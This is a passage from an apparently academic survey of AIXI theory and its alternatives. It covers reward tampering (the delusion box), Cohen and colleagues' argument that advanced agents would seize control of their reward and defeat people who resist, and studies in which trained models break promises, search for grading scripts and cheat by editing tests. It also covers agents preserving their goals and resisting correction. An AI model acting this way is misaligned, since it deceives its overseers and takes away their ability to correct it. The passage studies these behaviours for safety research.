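Adding these gives (s₁ + s₂) + (m₁ + m₂) = 2T. Neither bracket can be greater than T, so both must equal T. A robot that sweeps both rooms or mops both rooms therefore earns as much as one that does the task correctly.

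This result does not apply to AIXI, whose rewards may depend on the whole history. An environment can therefore give a reward of 1 whenever the agent's direction matches its first move. Legg and Hutter's environment that rewards alternating actions also depends on what the agent did earlier. Abel and colleagues deliberately exclude such rewards, partly because it is unclear whether an agent could learn them. With two actions and two possible percepts, there are more than a million possible histories after ten cycles, which is a serious problem for an agent that has to learn about each one separately. But AIXI's hypotheses are programs, and a short program can encode a rule that covers all of these histories.

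Another example from Bowling and colleagues does apply to AIXI. Suppose a designer wants a cleaning robot that would mop a certain room if it entered, though it never will. Two policies that differ only in what the robot would do in that room produce the same histories, so they earn the same rewards, even if rewards depend on the whole history. Bowling and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that goals concern outcomes. That assumption is reasonable for a cleaning robot, but someone who cares about an agent's character as well as its results would not accept it.

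### Goals that no sum can express

A goal that breaks one of the first four axioms is a bigger problem for AIXI, because memory cannot fix it. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with a limit can break independence. Suppose a taxi company wants to complete as many trips as possible while keeping expected risk at or below 2 points a day. Fast driving yields 10 trips and 4 points of risk, careful driving yields 6 trips and 2 points, and staying parked yields no trips and no risk. The company prefers careful driving because fast driving exceeds the limit. Now suppose it tosses a fair coin each morning and leaves the taxi parked if the coin lands heads. Over all days, driving fast when the coin lands tails averages 5 trips and 2 points of risk, and driving carefully averages 3 trips and 1 point. Both are within the limit, so the company now prefers fast driving. No utility function's average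 reproduces both preferences, so no reward signal can express them.

A defender could say the company should put a price on risk and subtract that price from the value of the trips. This would restore the axioms but replace the company's goal with a different one.

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar case against completeness. Happiness and justice, or a walk on the beach and a breakfast, may have no common measure. Being unable to compare two things is different from being indifferent between them, but a reward function must give each a number. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan admit that "dogma" is a harsh name for what Sutton offered as a hypothesis, and they do not want to abandon rewards. They want designers to know the limitations they accept when they use rewards, and to consider other ways of describing goals, including logical conditions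 and open-ended goals.

Their objection weakens the claim that AIXI's kind of standard covers every goal, but it does not show that a standard has to change over time. The taxi company could keep the same limit forever.

### Learning without a final solution

Another of the three dogmas is treating learning as a search for a solution. A program that learns backgammon or Go plays a huge number of games, reaches the best play it can, and may then stop learning. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan would also like researchers to study learning as adaptation, in which an agent keeps improving indefinitely.

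AIXI never stops learning, and it can respond to a change in the environment even after a million cycles without one. But its formula specifies the best response to every possible history before the first cycle begins. Learning determines which of these responses AIXI uses, without changing the responses themselves.

If no policy counts as the solution, it is unclear how to measure an agent's progress. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan leave open how to evaluate agents once optimality is no longer the aim, and whether standard measures such as regret (the reward an agent loses by not following the best policy) still apply.

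### How much depends on the prior

Hutter's notion of optimality has problems even if the reward and the way of adding it up stay fixed. It depends on the language in which AIXI's candidate programs are written. For pure prediction, changing the language adds at most a constant to the bound on errors. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI has no such guarantee, because its beliefs determine which actions it tries and therefore what evidence it gets.

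The main example is the dogmatic prior. For any computable policy, however poor, there is an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives only rewards of 0 once the agent departs from it. A suitable choice of language gives this environment a large weight in the prior. While the agent follows the policy, this environment and the normal one produce the same percepts, so experience never reduces that weight.

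Suppose the agent assigns the threat a probability of 10/11, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and obeying gives an expected average reward of 0.3. Disobeying would yield at most 1/11, or about 0.09, even if it led to perfect rewards in the normal environment. AIXI therefore obeys and never finds out that the threat is empty. With these numbers, programs in the original language need only about 4 extra bits to run in the new one.

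A dogmatic prior can make AIXI do worse than random guessing. If AIXI earns a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly, such a prior can hold it to a policy that gets only every third bit right. If AIXI has a finite lifetime, a language designed for that lifetime can make its percepts appear independent of its actions, so all actions have the same value.

The Legg–Hutter measure has the same weakness because it uses the same kind of weights. Leike and Hutter prove that an AIXI built with one prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the measure uses another. If the measure's prior is chosen suitably, an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. AIXI is therefore guaranteed the highest score only if it uses the same prior as the measure.

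Pareto optimality does not depend on the weights, but it excludes no policy. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. If a rival does better than a given policy in some environment, the two must at some point choose different actions after the same history. Some computable environment reproduces this history and then gives a reward of 1 forever for the first policy's action and 0 forever for any other. The rival does worse there, so it cannot be at least as good everywhere. In the table for the lever machine, the policy of pulling R twice lost to pulling it once because there were only two environments. The class of all computable environments includes one that gives less reward to an agent that does not pull R a second time.

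A fixed reward determines how good a policy is in each environment, but it cannot rank policies across environments until someone also chooses how much weight each environment gets. AIXI's prior supplies these weights, so AIXI is optimal only relative to that prior, and Leike and Hutter call it a relative theory of intelligence. Defenders of a fixed standard therefore cannot argue that AIXI achieves an objective optimum that agents with changing goals give up.

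Leike and Hutter acknowledge that the dogmatic languages in their examples are unnatural. A more natural language might avoid the problem, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of one. Markus Müller tried to weight languages by how easily they can simulate one another and found that no stable set of weights exists. Requiring short translations to and from a reference language only moves the problem to the choice of reference. The theory still uses priors that depend on the choice of language. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends AIXI to agents that model themselves as part of the world, and these agents also start from a Solomonoff-style prior.

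Another response is to require only that an agent eventually does as well as possible from wherever it then is, whatever its prior. Laurent Orseau proved that AIXI fails this test in some computable environments. It eventually stops exploring because its current strategy is good enough by its own estimates, so it can miss a later change for the better. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp adds periods of deliberate exploration and passes a weak version of the test, in which the average shortfall tends to zero. To pass, it has to take actions that, by its own estimates, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The test also ignores how the agent reached its situation. An agent that has fallen into a trap where every action earns 0 passes, because nothing it could do from there would earn more.

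## Reward tampering, and utility functions in place of rewards

The optimality results take the reward as given. But a robot that can reach its own dirt sensor can cover it, and the resulting rewards count the same as any others in AIXI's formula. Reward tampering, or wireheading, is when an agent raises its reward by interfering with the process that produces or delivers it. People who work on the theory, including Hutter, raised this objection to AIXI, and it led several of them to look for something better than reward for an agent to maximize.

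### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau use an imaginary device called the delusion box to model tampering. The box sits between the world and the agent's senses. Each of the agent's actions includes an ordinary action in the world and a program for the box. The world sends out a percept, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the result. At first the program passes everything on unchanged. The agent doesn't know in advance that the box exists, but Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough to think it probably does.

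They compare four agents that predict and plan as AIXI does but differ in what they score and how they weight the future.

| Agent | What earns a high score | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | A high reward in each percept | Sets every reward to 1 |
| Goal | Observations that show the goal achieved, the sooner the better | Shows itself those observations |
| Prediction | Correct predictions of its percepts | Replaces its percepts with a predictable sequence |
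| Knowledge | Ruling out as many candidate environments as possible | Does not use it consistently |

Let p be the probability that the box exists, and r the average reward the reward agent expects in that case if it leaves the box alone. Using the box brings an average reward of at least p. Leaving it alone brings at most p × r + (1 − p), which assumes the maximum reward of 1 in every cycle if there is no box. The agent therefore uses the box once p exceeds 1/(2 − r), if not sooner. This threshold is 2/3 when r is 0.5 and about 0.91 when r is 0.9. A higher r can delay the tampering, but can prevent it only if r is 1.

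The goal agent uses the box even more readily, because its score halves with every cycle it takes. If cleaning a room takes ten cycles and the box can show a clean room in one, the agent uses the box once p exceeds 1/512. Replacing the reward with a goal therefore doesn't solve the problem if the agent relies on its observations to tell whether it has met the goal.

The knowledge agent gains nothing from percepts it has written itself, because they contain no information about the world behind the box and so cannot rule out any hypotheses about that world. Ring and Orseau make this argument for a version of the agent that already knows the true environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They call most of their reasoning "arguments" rather than proofs.

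The reward agent changes only its reward and can still observe its surroundings, whereas the goal and prediction agents have to replace their observations and so lose sight of theirs. This difference matters in a second model, where the agent's program is stored in the world and can be overwritten by it. Ring and Orseau consider a special case in which the only replacement is a simpleton program that always takes the same action and sets the box to output 0. The best reward agent then earns 1 for as long as its original program survives, and 0 afterwards. An agent whose sole aim was to preserve its program would get the same scores, so the two behave identically.

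The prediction agent has to look at the world to see threats coming, but looking causes prediction errors. The goal agent might first make itself safe by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and only then use the box. The knowledge agent also protects its program, because it needs its intelligence to keep learning, but survival alone has no utility for it.

### Would an agent find the box by itself?

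The delusion box makes tampering easy. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, consider how an advanced agent might come to tamper without one. People send a reward to indicate that something about the world is satisfactory. The agent has to work out what that is, and it may conclude that the sending of the reward itself satisfied them, which no observation can refute.

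Michael Cohen explains the argument in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. In his example, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that says how good the world is. A camera films the display, and a computer passes the number to the agent as its reward. Two hypotheses fit all past rewards equally well: the reward is either the number on the box (the "distal" hypothesis) or the number the camera records (the "proximal" hypothesis). The agent can test them by holding a paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward matches the number on the paper, so the agent rejects the distal hypothesis and tries to control what the camera records.

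The argument rests on six premises:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It does not start with an overwhelming bias towards the distal hypothesis.
4. Experiments cost little compared with what the agent can gain.
5. Its possible actions include some plan that would give it lasting control of its reward.
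6. It can beat weaker opponents, including people who try to stop it, whenever winning is possible.

AIXI satisfies the first two premises almost by definition. Holding up the sheet of paper is the same kind of experiment as pulling lever R to find out whether it gives reward. Whether the third premise holds depends on the lengths of the programs. If the program for the proximal hypothesis is 10 bits longer than the one for the distal hypothesis, the proximal hypothesis starts with about a thousandth of the weight, and testing it may still be worthwhile if the agent has a long future. If the program is 100 bits longer, AIXI would practically ignore the proximal hypothesis.

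Cohen expects the third premise to fail for a chess program, because the hypothesis "I am rewarded for winning" is much simpler than one about Earth and a computer that simulates the game. But an agent that already needs a detailed model of cameras and computers for its work can represent the proximal hypothesis with little added complexity. The fourth premise fails for an agent that counts only its next few rewards, because experiments take up too much of that time. Cohen has also designed an agent that violates the second premise.

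Someone could try to teach the agent that the paper doesn't count by pressing a button whenever a reward is false. But all the evidence would then also fit a new proximal hypothesis, that the reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button. Cohen thinks it is worth investigating whether many such exceptions could make the proximal hypothesis too complicated for the agent to consider.

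The argument relies on its last two premises, 5 and 6, to get from a faulty reward to a catastrophe. An agent with a long horizon gains by reducing the risk of losing its reward from one in a million to one in ten million, and it has no reason to leave people the energy they need to grow food. If it tampered without securing control, people would switch it off. Cohen therefore doubts that agents too weak to take over would do anything visibly bad, which makes the argument hard to test in advance. Nor can any theorem about AIXI establish premises 5 and 6, which are claims about the world.

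### Death and the zero point of reward

Adding the same constant to every reward normally makes no difference to what an agent does, because it raises the value of every policy equally. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, show that it can change the behavior of agents like AIXI. Some candidate programs print percepts for a while and then print nothing more, so AIXI's probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying, since an agent that receives no further percepts takes no further actions.

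They prove that a reward-maximizing agent treats this kind of death exactly like a state that gives a reward of 0 forever. Nobody has to choose this value, because the sum of rewards stops growing at death. But the value stays at 0 even if a designer shifts all the other rewards.

In the earlier example, the cautious policy is worth 1 and the bold one, which risks ending the interaction in every cycle, is worth 2/3. If the designer subtracts 3 from every reward, the cautious policy is worth −2 and the bold one −1/3, so the bold policy now ranks higher. An action certain to end the interaction would be worth 0, more than either policy.

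Martin and colleagues prove the general result for an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative, death is the worst possible outcome, and the agent avoids any action that brings certain death, provided some other action has a positive value. If rewards are always negative, death is the best possible outcome, and the agent chooses certain death whenever it can. They suggest that designers might use negative rewards as a tripwire, so that an agent would terminate itself once it became intelligent enough to be dangerous.

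AIXI's case is more complicated because it has to learn about its environment. It can never observe its own death, and each cycle it survives lowers the weight of a hypothesis that includes a risk of death relative to the same hypothesis without that risk. Its estimate of the danger on its actual course therefore tends towards zero, even if the true danger is high. It may still expect an untried action to be deadly. The theorem thus doesn't show that a shift in rewards would make AIXI itself suicidal. It does show that the zero point is part of the standard of success, and not only a convenient choice of units.

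### Evidence from trained models

AIXI pursues reward by definition, but a trained neural network contains no formula that makes it do so. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network to make rewarded outputs more likely, and the network may end up pursuing something else that happened to earn reward. The researcher Alex Turner defends this view in his essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*. One of the Hear This Idea interviewers compared such training to breeding dogs, where the breeder selects the best performers but no dog learns that it is being bred. Cohen replied that an agent facing new tasks must treat some observations as evidence of what it should achieve, and that it could hardly become far better than any person at getting reward without trying to.

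Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested the question on language models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). During training, an automated grader scores a model's outputs. A model that tries to please the grader and a model that does what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell the two apart, the researchers changed what the models believed about the grader.

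They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, that described a fictional situation. In one set, the grader rewards a certain programming style and users prefer the opposite. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. They trained one copy of a model on each set and gave both copies the same tasks. The more the copies differ, each towards the style its documents say the grader rewards, the more reward-seeking the model is. The documents describe only what people and graders prefer, never how an AI behaves, so the models cannot imitate an example.

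The design conveys the grader's preference through documents because a capable model might recognize a test if the prompt merely stated it. If the documents described only the grader, a helpful model might infer that users share its preference. Højmark and colleagues observed such inferences in early experiments, so they set the grader against a second authority, which was either the users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, an invented European law.

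They checked the method on three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, the users and the leadership respectively. The method identified the right authority, except that the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader over users on three of the four tests.

They then applied the method to four stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. On average over 14 coding tests, the grader's influence grew relative to that of every other authority, while the other authorities' influence relative to one another changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on some tests and uncertain on others.

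In another experiment, on honesty, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing the task. In the documents, the grader and OpenAI's leadership disagree, with one favouring completion and the other honesty. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Grader supposedly rewards completion | Grader supposedly rewards honesty |
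|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern. Højmark and colleagues also examined two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one feature of programming style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15.

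These results count against the idea that training by reward never produces a model that cares about reward. But the evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run, most of the tasks were short, and training on the documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs. The measure also doesn't show whether a model values the grader's approval as a final goal or seeks it as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* warns that several other motivations are similar to reward-seeking and about as plausible, but carry different risks.

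Pleasing a grader also differs from tampering with it, though some observed behavior comes closer to tampering. Højmark and colleagues report that o3 checkpoints searched for the grader, for example by opening the grading script, in up to a third of samples on tests meant to reveal reward-seeking. They also cite an evaluation by the organization METR in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a secret set of tests. Neither case involves the lasting seizure of a reward signal that Cohen's argument predicts for much more capable agents.

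### Candidate utility functions

The simplest replacement for reward is a utility function of everything the agent has observed. On its own, this fails for the same reason the goal agent uses the delusion box. The agent could hack its input channel to see good things instead of making good things happen, as Mennen points out in *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* (2012).

Daniel Dewey proposed a different approach in 2011. His value learner does not know its utility function at the start. It has a set of candidates and a rule that gives each candidate U a probability for every history h. The agent scores a possible future history by averaging over the candidates:

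score of h = Σ P(U | h) × U(h), summed over every candidate U.

The agent then chooses the action with the highest expected score. The formula uses the probabilities the agent would hold at the end of that history, so the agent accounts for what it might still learn about its values.

*Value learners and wireheading* illustrates this with a drone that delivers a sandwich to someone's workplace or home. The right utility function depends on where the person is. Suppose the drone assigns a probability of 0.6 to the workplace, a correct delivery scores 1, and the delay from asking first subtracts 0.1. The expected score is 0.6 for flying straight to the workplace and 0.9 for asking first, so the drone has a reason to ask even though nobody rewards it for asking.

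The rule for updating the probabilities causes the main difficulty. Suppose a cleaning robot considers it equally likely that its owner wants the whole house clean or only the hall. It can score 0.5 on the first task and 1 on the second. If it asks a neutral question and follows the answer, its expected score is 0.75. If it asks a leading question that gets the answer "only the hall" nine times out of ten, and its rule treats every answer as true, its expected score is 0.95, so it will ask the leading question.

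Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, works out when agents that learn their values face this problem, and describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids it. An updating rule that treats answers to leading questions as uninformative would also help, because the robot would gain nothing by asking them. But the designer would then have to specify correctly what counts as evidence about human wishes, which may be nearly as hard as specifying the wishes. And if the candidate functions depend only on observations, the value learner has as much reason to use the delusion box as the goal agent does.

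### Utility computed from the world model

In response to the delusion box, Bill Hibbard proposed an agent that first uses its history to infer a model of its environment, including parts it can't observe directly. The agent then computes utility from the states of that model.

For the cleaning robot, the model might contain both the state of the floor and the reading of the dirt sensor. Sweeping cleans the floor and so produces a clean reading, while covering the sensor changes only the reading. An agent that maximizes the reading rates both plans equally and picks whichever is easier. Hibbard's agent uses its present model to work out what each plan would do to the floor, so it gives covering the sensor a low score. It also has a reason to keep its sensor working, because it needs accurate information to clean well.

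This works only if the agent can find the floor in its model. The designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned anything, so the function must describe a pattern for the agent to look for later. Hibbard acknowledges that such a description contains assumptions about the environment and won't work in every possible one, though he expects it to work for agents that people design for the physical world. AIXI makes no such assumptions, so an agent that resists this kind of tampering gives up some of the generality that made AIXI attractive. The agent may also be wrong about the floor, in which case it will try to improve something that exists only in its model.

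### Ontological crises

Even if the agent finds the right pattern, it may later replace its model with a better one, and a utility function defined on the old model's states may have no meaning in the new one. Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis, where "ontology" means the set of things and states that a model contains. For example, the robot's first model might describe each floor tile as either clean, with a utility of 1, or dirty, with a utility of 0. Its next model might describe layers of wax, dust and bacteria, and contain no state called "clean".

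De Blanc proposed translating the function by comparing how the two models behave. The agent looks for a probabilistic matching of new states to old ones that makes the effects of actions as similar as possible in both models. Each new state then receives the average utility of the old states it matches, weighted by probability. If a waxed tile with a trace of dust corresponds to "clean" with probability 0.7 and "dirty" with probability 0.3, its utility is 0.7.

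The method lets the agent continue, but things that behave similarly in the old and new models may not mean the same thing. If two things in the new model respond identically to everything the robot does, the comparison cannot show which one the old function referred to. The designer may care very much about the difference, for example if one is dirt and the other is a pattern in the stone.

AIXI avoids this problem because every candidate program, whatever world it describes, outputs a reward as part of each percept. The sum of rewards therefore keeps its meaning however much the agent's beliefs change. But the reward is also easy to tamper with, because it is defined at the agent's input and not in the world. If the goal is instead defined in the agent's world model, covering a sensor does not satisfy it, but the goal can lose its meaning when the agent replaces that model with a better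 one.

### Knowledge and learned values

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) removes the outside source of reward. He describes his agent as halfway between Solomonoff's theory of prediction and AIXI. The agent needs no teacher, and its goal is to explore its world completely. The version that Ring and Orseau use scores a history by the total weight of the candidate environments that still fit it, and tries to minimize this weight.

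On the lever machine with only Dud (weight 0.8) and Jackpot (weight 0.2), pulling L rules out neither program, so the remaining weight stays at 1. Pulling R leaves 0.8 if Dud is true and 0.2 if Jackpot is true, so the expected remaining weight is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The knowledge agent therefore pulls R even with only one cycle left, whereas AIXI does so only if it has enough cycles left to gain reward from what it learns. Afterwards the knowledge agent has no preference between the levers, even if one gives twice as much reward.

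Orseau proves that for certain horizons his agent eventually does as well as possible by its own measure, a guarantee that AIXI lacks. But random noise misleads the agent if all its hypotheses are deterministic programs. Every random symbol rules out many of them, so the agent treats a screen of static as an endless source of knowledge. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter later dealt with this by scoring only what a percept reveals about which environment is the true one. A more basic limitation is that people seldom want only knowledge from a machine, and the score does not stop the agent from taking a house apart to learn how it was built.

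Alexey Potapov and Sergey Rodionov propose an extension of AIXI that keeps rewards, but only to help the agent begin learning values. The agent comes to value general states of the world rather than the rewards that first drew its attention to them. They imagine it as an infant among mature agents, such as people, whose values it has to discover and adopt. They tested the idea in a simple simulated environment and concluded that it was feasible.

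The proposal resembles an ordinary account of upbringing, in which a child first shares for praise and later comes to care about other people. But the designer has to decide how long reward should influence the agent's values. If reward can always correct them, the agent may still be able to change them by tampering with the reward. If reward loses its influence early, the agent keeps whatever mistakes it has made by then. An agent that learns human values from human behaviour also has to separate what people want from what they do by mistake.

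### Utilities over whole histories

Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI to other utility functions of the history. Their extension covers the knowledge agent and many other designs, and it allows percepts without any reward. Because a history contains actions as well as percepts, a designer could use the theory to state a better goal, such as one that gives low utility to any history in which the agent reprograms a delusion box. The theory does not supply that goal, though, and the designer would have to recognize every such action in advance.

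Some utility functions have no optimal policy. Suppose an agent earns a single reward of 1 − 1/t if it first presses a button in cycle t, and nothing if it never does. Pressing in cycle 10 earns 0.9, and pressing in cycle 100 earns 0.99. Waiting one more cycle before pressing always earns more, but waiting forever earns nothing, so no policy is optimal. Wyeth and Hutter exclude such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous, which means that events far enough in the future can make only a small difference to the utility of a history. They prove that an optimal policy then exists.

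A second difficulty is that some candidate programs stop printing, and AIXI can't filter them out. With rewards, the agent could add up those it had received before the program stopped. A general utility function may have no value for an unfinished history, so the theory needs a rule for interpreting the missing predictions.

If the gap means death, as Martin and colleagues propose, the designer must assign a utility to every history that might end early. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that an agent's chance of dying tends to match the missing probability. They find it equally natural to interpret the gap as ignorance, where the program has stopped making predictions but the world may continue in any way. Each way of filling the gap gives a different set of probabilities, and the agent has no basis for choosing among them. Wyeth and Hutter therefore study a rule called the Choquet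 integral, which here gives the lowest expected utility under any of these sets of probabilities.

Suppose hypotheses with half the total weight predict a complete history with a utility of 0.6. The rest stop partway, at a point from which the final utility could be anything from 0.2 to 1. If a designer has given death at that point a utility of 0.5, the expected utility is 0.55. Under the pessimistic rule, it is 0.4. If the agent ignores the hypotheses that have stopped and rescales the weights of the others, as is usually proposed for Solomonoff's theory, it is 0.6.

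For ordinary AIXI, the first two interpretations usually agree. If rewards are never negative and can be 0, the worst continuation is an endless series of zeros, which adds nothing to the total, just like death. The interpretations can disagree if the lowest possible reward is 1, as the cautious and bold agents show. Under the pessimistic rule, the bold agent is counted as receiving 1 in every cycle after its interaction ends. This raises its expected total from 2/3 to 4/3, above the cautious agent's 1. The recommended action therefore depends on how a theorist interprets a gap in the predictions, even though the rewards and percept probabilities are the same.

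For suitable utility functions, a computer can approach the value under the pessimistic rule from below. Under the death interpretation, this may be impossible if some rewards are negative. Wyeth and Hutter do not regard this technical advantage as a justification for pessimism, and they leave open whether another way of filling the gap has better philosophical support.

### Which of these standards can change

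A value learner's standard is as fixed as AIXI's, although its goals seem to change. It scores a history by averaging U(h) over the candidates, and this average is itself a single function of the history, which the designer fixes by choosing the candidates and the updating rule. The cleaning robot may spend the morning on the hall and the afternoon on the whole house because its owner has corrected it. The correction changes the robot's information but not how it ranks complete histories.

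The same holds for the knowledge agent, which always tries to rule out environments, and for every utility function in Wyeth and Hutter's theory. Hibbard's agent also has a fixed standard, as long as its utility function keeps the same meaning when its model of the environment improves. These designs differ from AIXI in what they score. Whether such an agent would rewrite its own utility function if it could is a separate question.

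An ontological crisis is different because the old function no longer ranks the possibilities the agent now considers, and the translated function depends on which model the agent learned. If Potapov and Rodionov's agent plans at each moment with the values it has learned so far, it may even reject a complete history in March and prefer the same history in April. An agent that maximizes a single function of the history cannot reverse its preference this way, however much it learns in between.

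## Whether a maximizer would change its own goal

AIXI cannot edit itself, because the theory treats the agent as separate from its environment. A robot that ran a similar program on a physical computer might find a way to rewrite that program, including the part that defines success.

### The argument for goal preservation

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference talk, argues that almost any sufficiently powerful AI system would protect its goal. The argument has four steps:

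1. The agent judges every action, including a change to its own goal, by its present goal.
2. Whatever goal the agent has later will determine what it does later.
3. A successor with a different goal will usually achieve less of the present one.
4. The change therefore scores badly, so the agent avoids it and resists anyone who tries to impose it.

Omohundro gives the example of an agent that loves books until an arsonist changes its goal to burning them. Few changes could be worse according to its original goal. The same objection applies to milder changes. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a chess robot resists being made to value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

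The argument holds even if the agent values its goal's survival only as a means to achieving that goal. A chess robot protects its goal of playing chess, like its power supply, because doing so lets it play more games. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists preserving the final goal among the instrumental goals useful for almost any final goal. The agent may still change other parts of itself. Omohundro expects such systems to keep improving their algorithms, but to work out exactly what their goals are first, so that no improvement accidentally changes those goals.

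He allows three exceptions. A utility function might refer to itself, for example by rewarding the agent for every moment its stored utility function has the value zero. Storing the function might take so much memory that the agent gains by deleting parts it never expects to use. Or the agent might change its goal to make a threat credible. He considers the first two unlikely in practice, but later writers have given the third much more attention than he did.

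### Three ways to value the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues turned the argument into theorems in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). In their model, one part of each action affects the world, and the other selects the policy or utility function the agent will use from the next cycle on. The agent can make any such change at any time and knows what it is selecting.

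Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and earns rewards between 0 and 1. A bug in the interface lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that gives every situation a value of 1. Whether it submits the command depends on how it values the future.

Suppose each cycle's weight is 0.9 times the previous cycle's, so the weights add up to 10. The agent expects an average reward of 0.6 per cycle if it keeps trying to win, and 0.1 if a successor that no longer cares about chess takes over in the next cycle.

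| Agent | Utility function it uses to score the future | Whose later actions it predicts | Value of keeping the goal | Value of the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Makes no difference here | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The present one | Its present self's | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | The present one | Its successor's | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent submits the command, since every future then gets the maximum score. Everitt and colleagues prove that this is optimal for any hedonistic agent, whatever its original goal. In the worst case, its only goal afterwards is to survive so that it keeps receiving that score. The ignorant agent is indifferent to whether it submits the command, because it assumes that it will go on playing as before either way. It may therefore wreck its own program by accident.

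Only the realistic agent preserves its goal. It foresees that its successor would play badly and counts this as a loss, because it still scores the future by chess results. The general proof works one cycle at a time. If a possible successor would act worse than the original policy after some percept, judged by the original utility function, selecting it has a lower expected value, so an optimal agent does not select it. The successor it does select is therefore also optimal by the original function, and the same reasoning applies to the next change. The agent may still make harmless changes, such as one that speeds up a calculation.

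Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already proved that an agent would change neither its utility function nor its discounting if it modifies itself only for a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues removed that condition. They admit that the realistic agent's good performance is nearly a tautology, because its value function is defined as expected performance by the original standard. The theorem is still useful for showing that Omohundro's argument depends on the agent foreseeing the effects of self-modification and judging the whole future by its present goal.

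AIXI meets only the second requirement. Everitt and colleagues note that agents designed as separate from their environment are typically ignorant ones. AIXI's formula takes a maximum in every later cycle, which assumes that the agent will still exist and still choose by total reward. AIXI therefore has no drive to preserve its goal, which stays fixed because the theory provides no way to change it.

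Whether the hedonistic agent changes its goal at all is also debatable. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) discuss an agent that inflates its internal measure of progress, and conclude that its designers had mistaken its goal from the start. By the same reasoning, the hedonistic agent always had one fixed standard, the score it would give itself at the time.

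Because the realistic agent preserves its goal, it resists correction if its designers made a mistake in the original utility function. If it learns its values by replacing one utility function with another, it has a reason to modify itself so that it stops learning. Potapov and Rodionov's agent might face this problem if it could foresee its April preferences while still holding its March values. The theorem also doesn't rule out reward tampering. The chess agent leaves its utility function alone, but it may still reprogram the chessboard to report wins.

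### Foreseeing a change it cannot stop

Sometimes an agent knows that its goal will change and can do nothing about it. A commenter replying to Heinisch in *Universal agents and utility functions* gave a small example. An agent chooses between A and B twice, and between the two choices a program swaps two entries in the agent's table of payoffs.

| Choices | Payoff by the first standard | Payoff by the second standard |
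|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 10 | −1 |
| A, then B | −1 | 10 |
| B, then A | 0 | 0 |
| B, then B | 1 | 1 |

Without the swap, the agent would choose A twice and get 10. With it, the agent will make its second choice by the second standard, and will choose B whether it opened with A (10 is more than −1) or with B (1 is more than 0). By the first standard, A followed by B is worth −1, and B followed by B is worth 1. An agent that foresees the swap and keeps judging by its first standard therefore opens with B.

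An ignorant agent chooses A first, expecting 10, but ends up with −1 by its original standard. An agent that judges outcomes only by its final standard also chooses A first, and gets the 10 it expected.

The example shows how strongly an agent can be motivated to preserve its goal. By its first standard, the foresighted agent loses 9 points if the swap happens, so it would give up anything less than 9 to prevent it. Because of its caution, it gets only 1 by either standard, although A, B would have been worth 10 to its later self. The commenter compared such an agent to a group of agents, one for each utility function, playing a game against one another.

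Heinisch doubted that AIXI could find this solution, since it does not model itself as part of the world and so would not foresee its own later choice. Another commenter pointed out that some versions of AIXI have the problem even without a swap. If the horizon moves forward as the agent ages, it plans today as if it would stop counting rewards at a certain cycle, but tomorrow it counts rewards beyond that cycle. The agent can therefore abandon its own plan even if its utility function stays the same.

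### Is giving up a goal irrational?

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, reject the claim that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. They distinguish taking suitable means to one's ends from choosing those ends for good reasons. Omohundro's argument relies only on the first, but they argue that an agent that drops a goal never fails to take the means to a goal it has, because it does what the goal requires until the change and no longer has the goal afterward.

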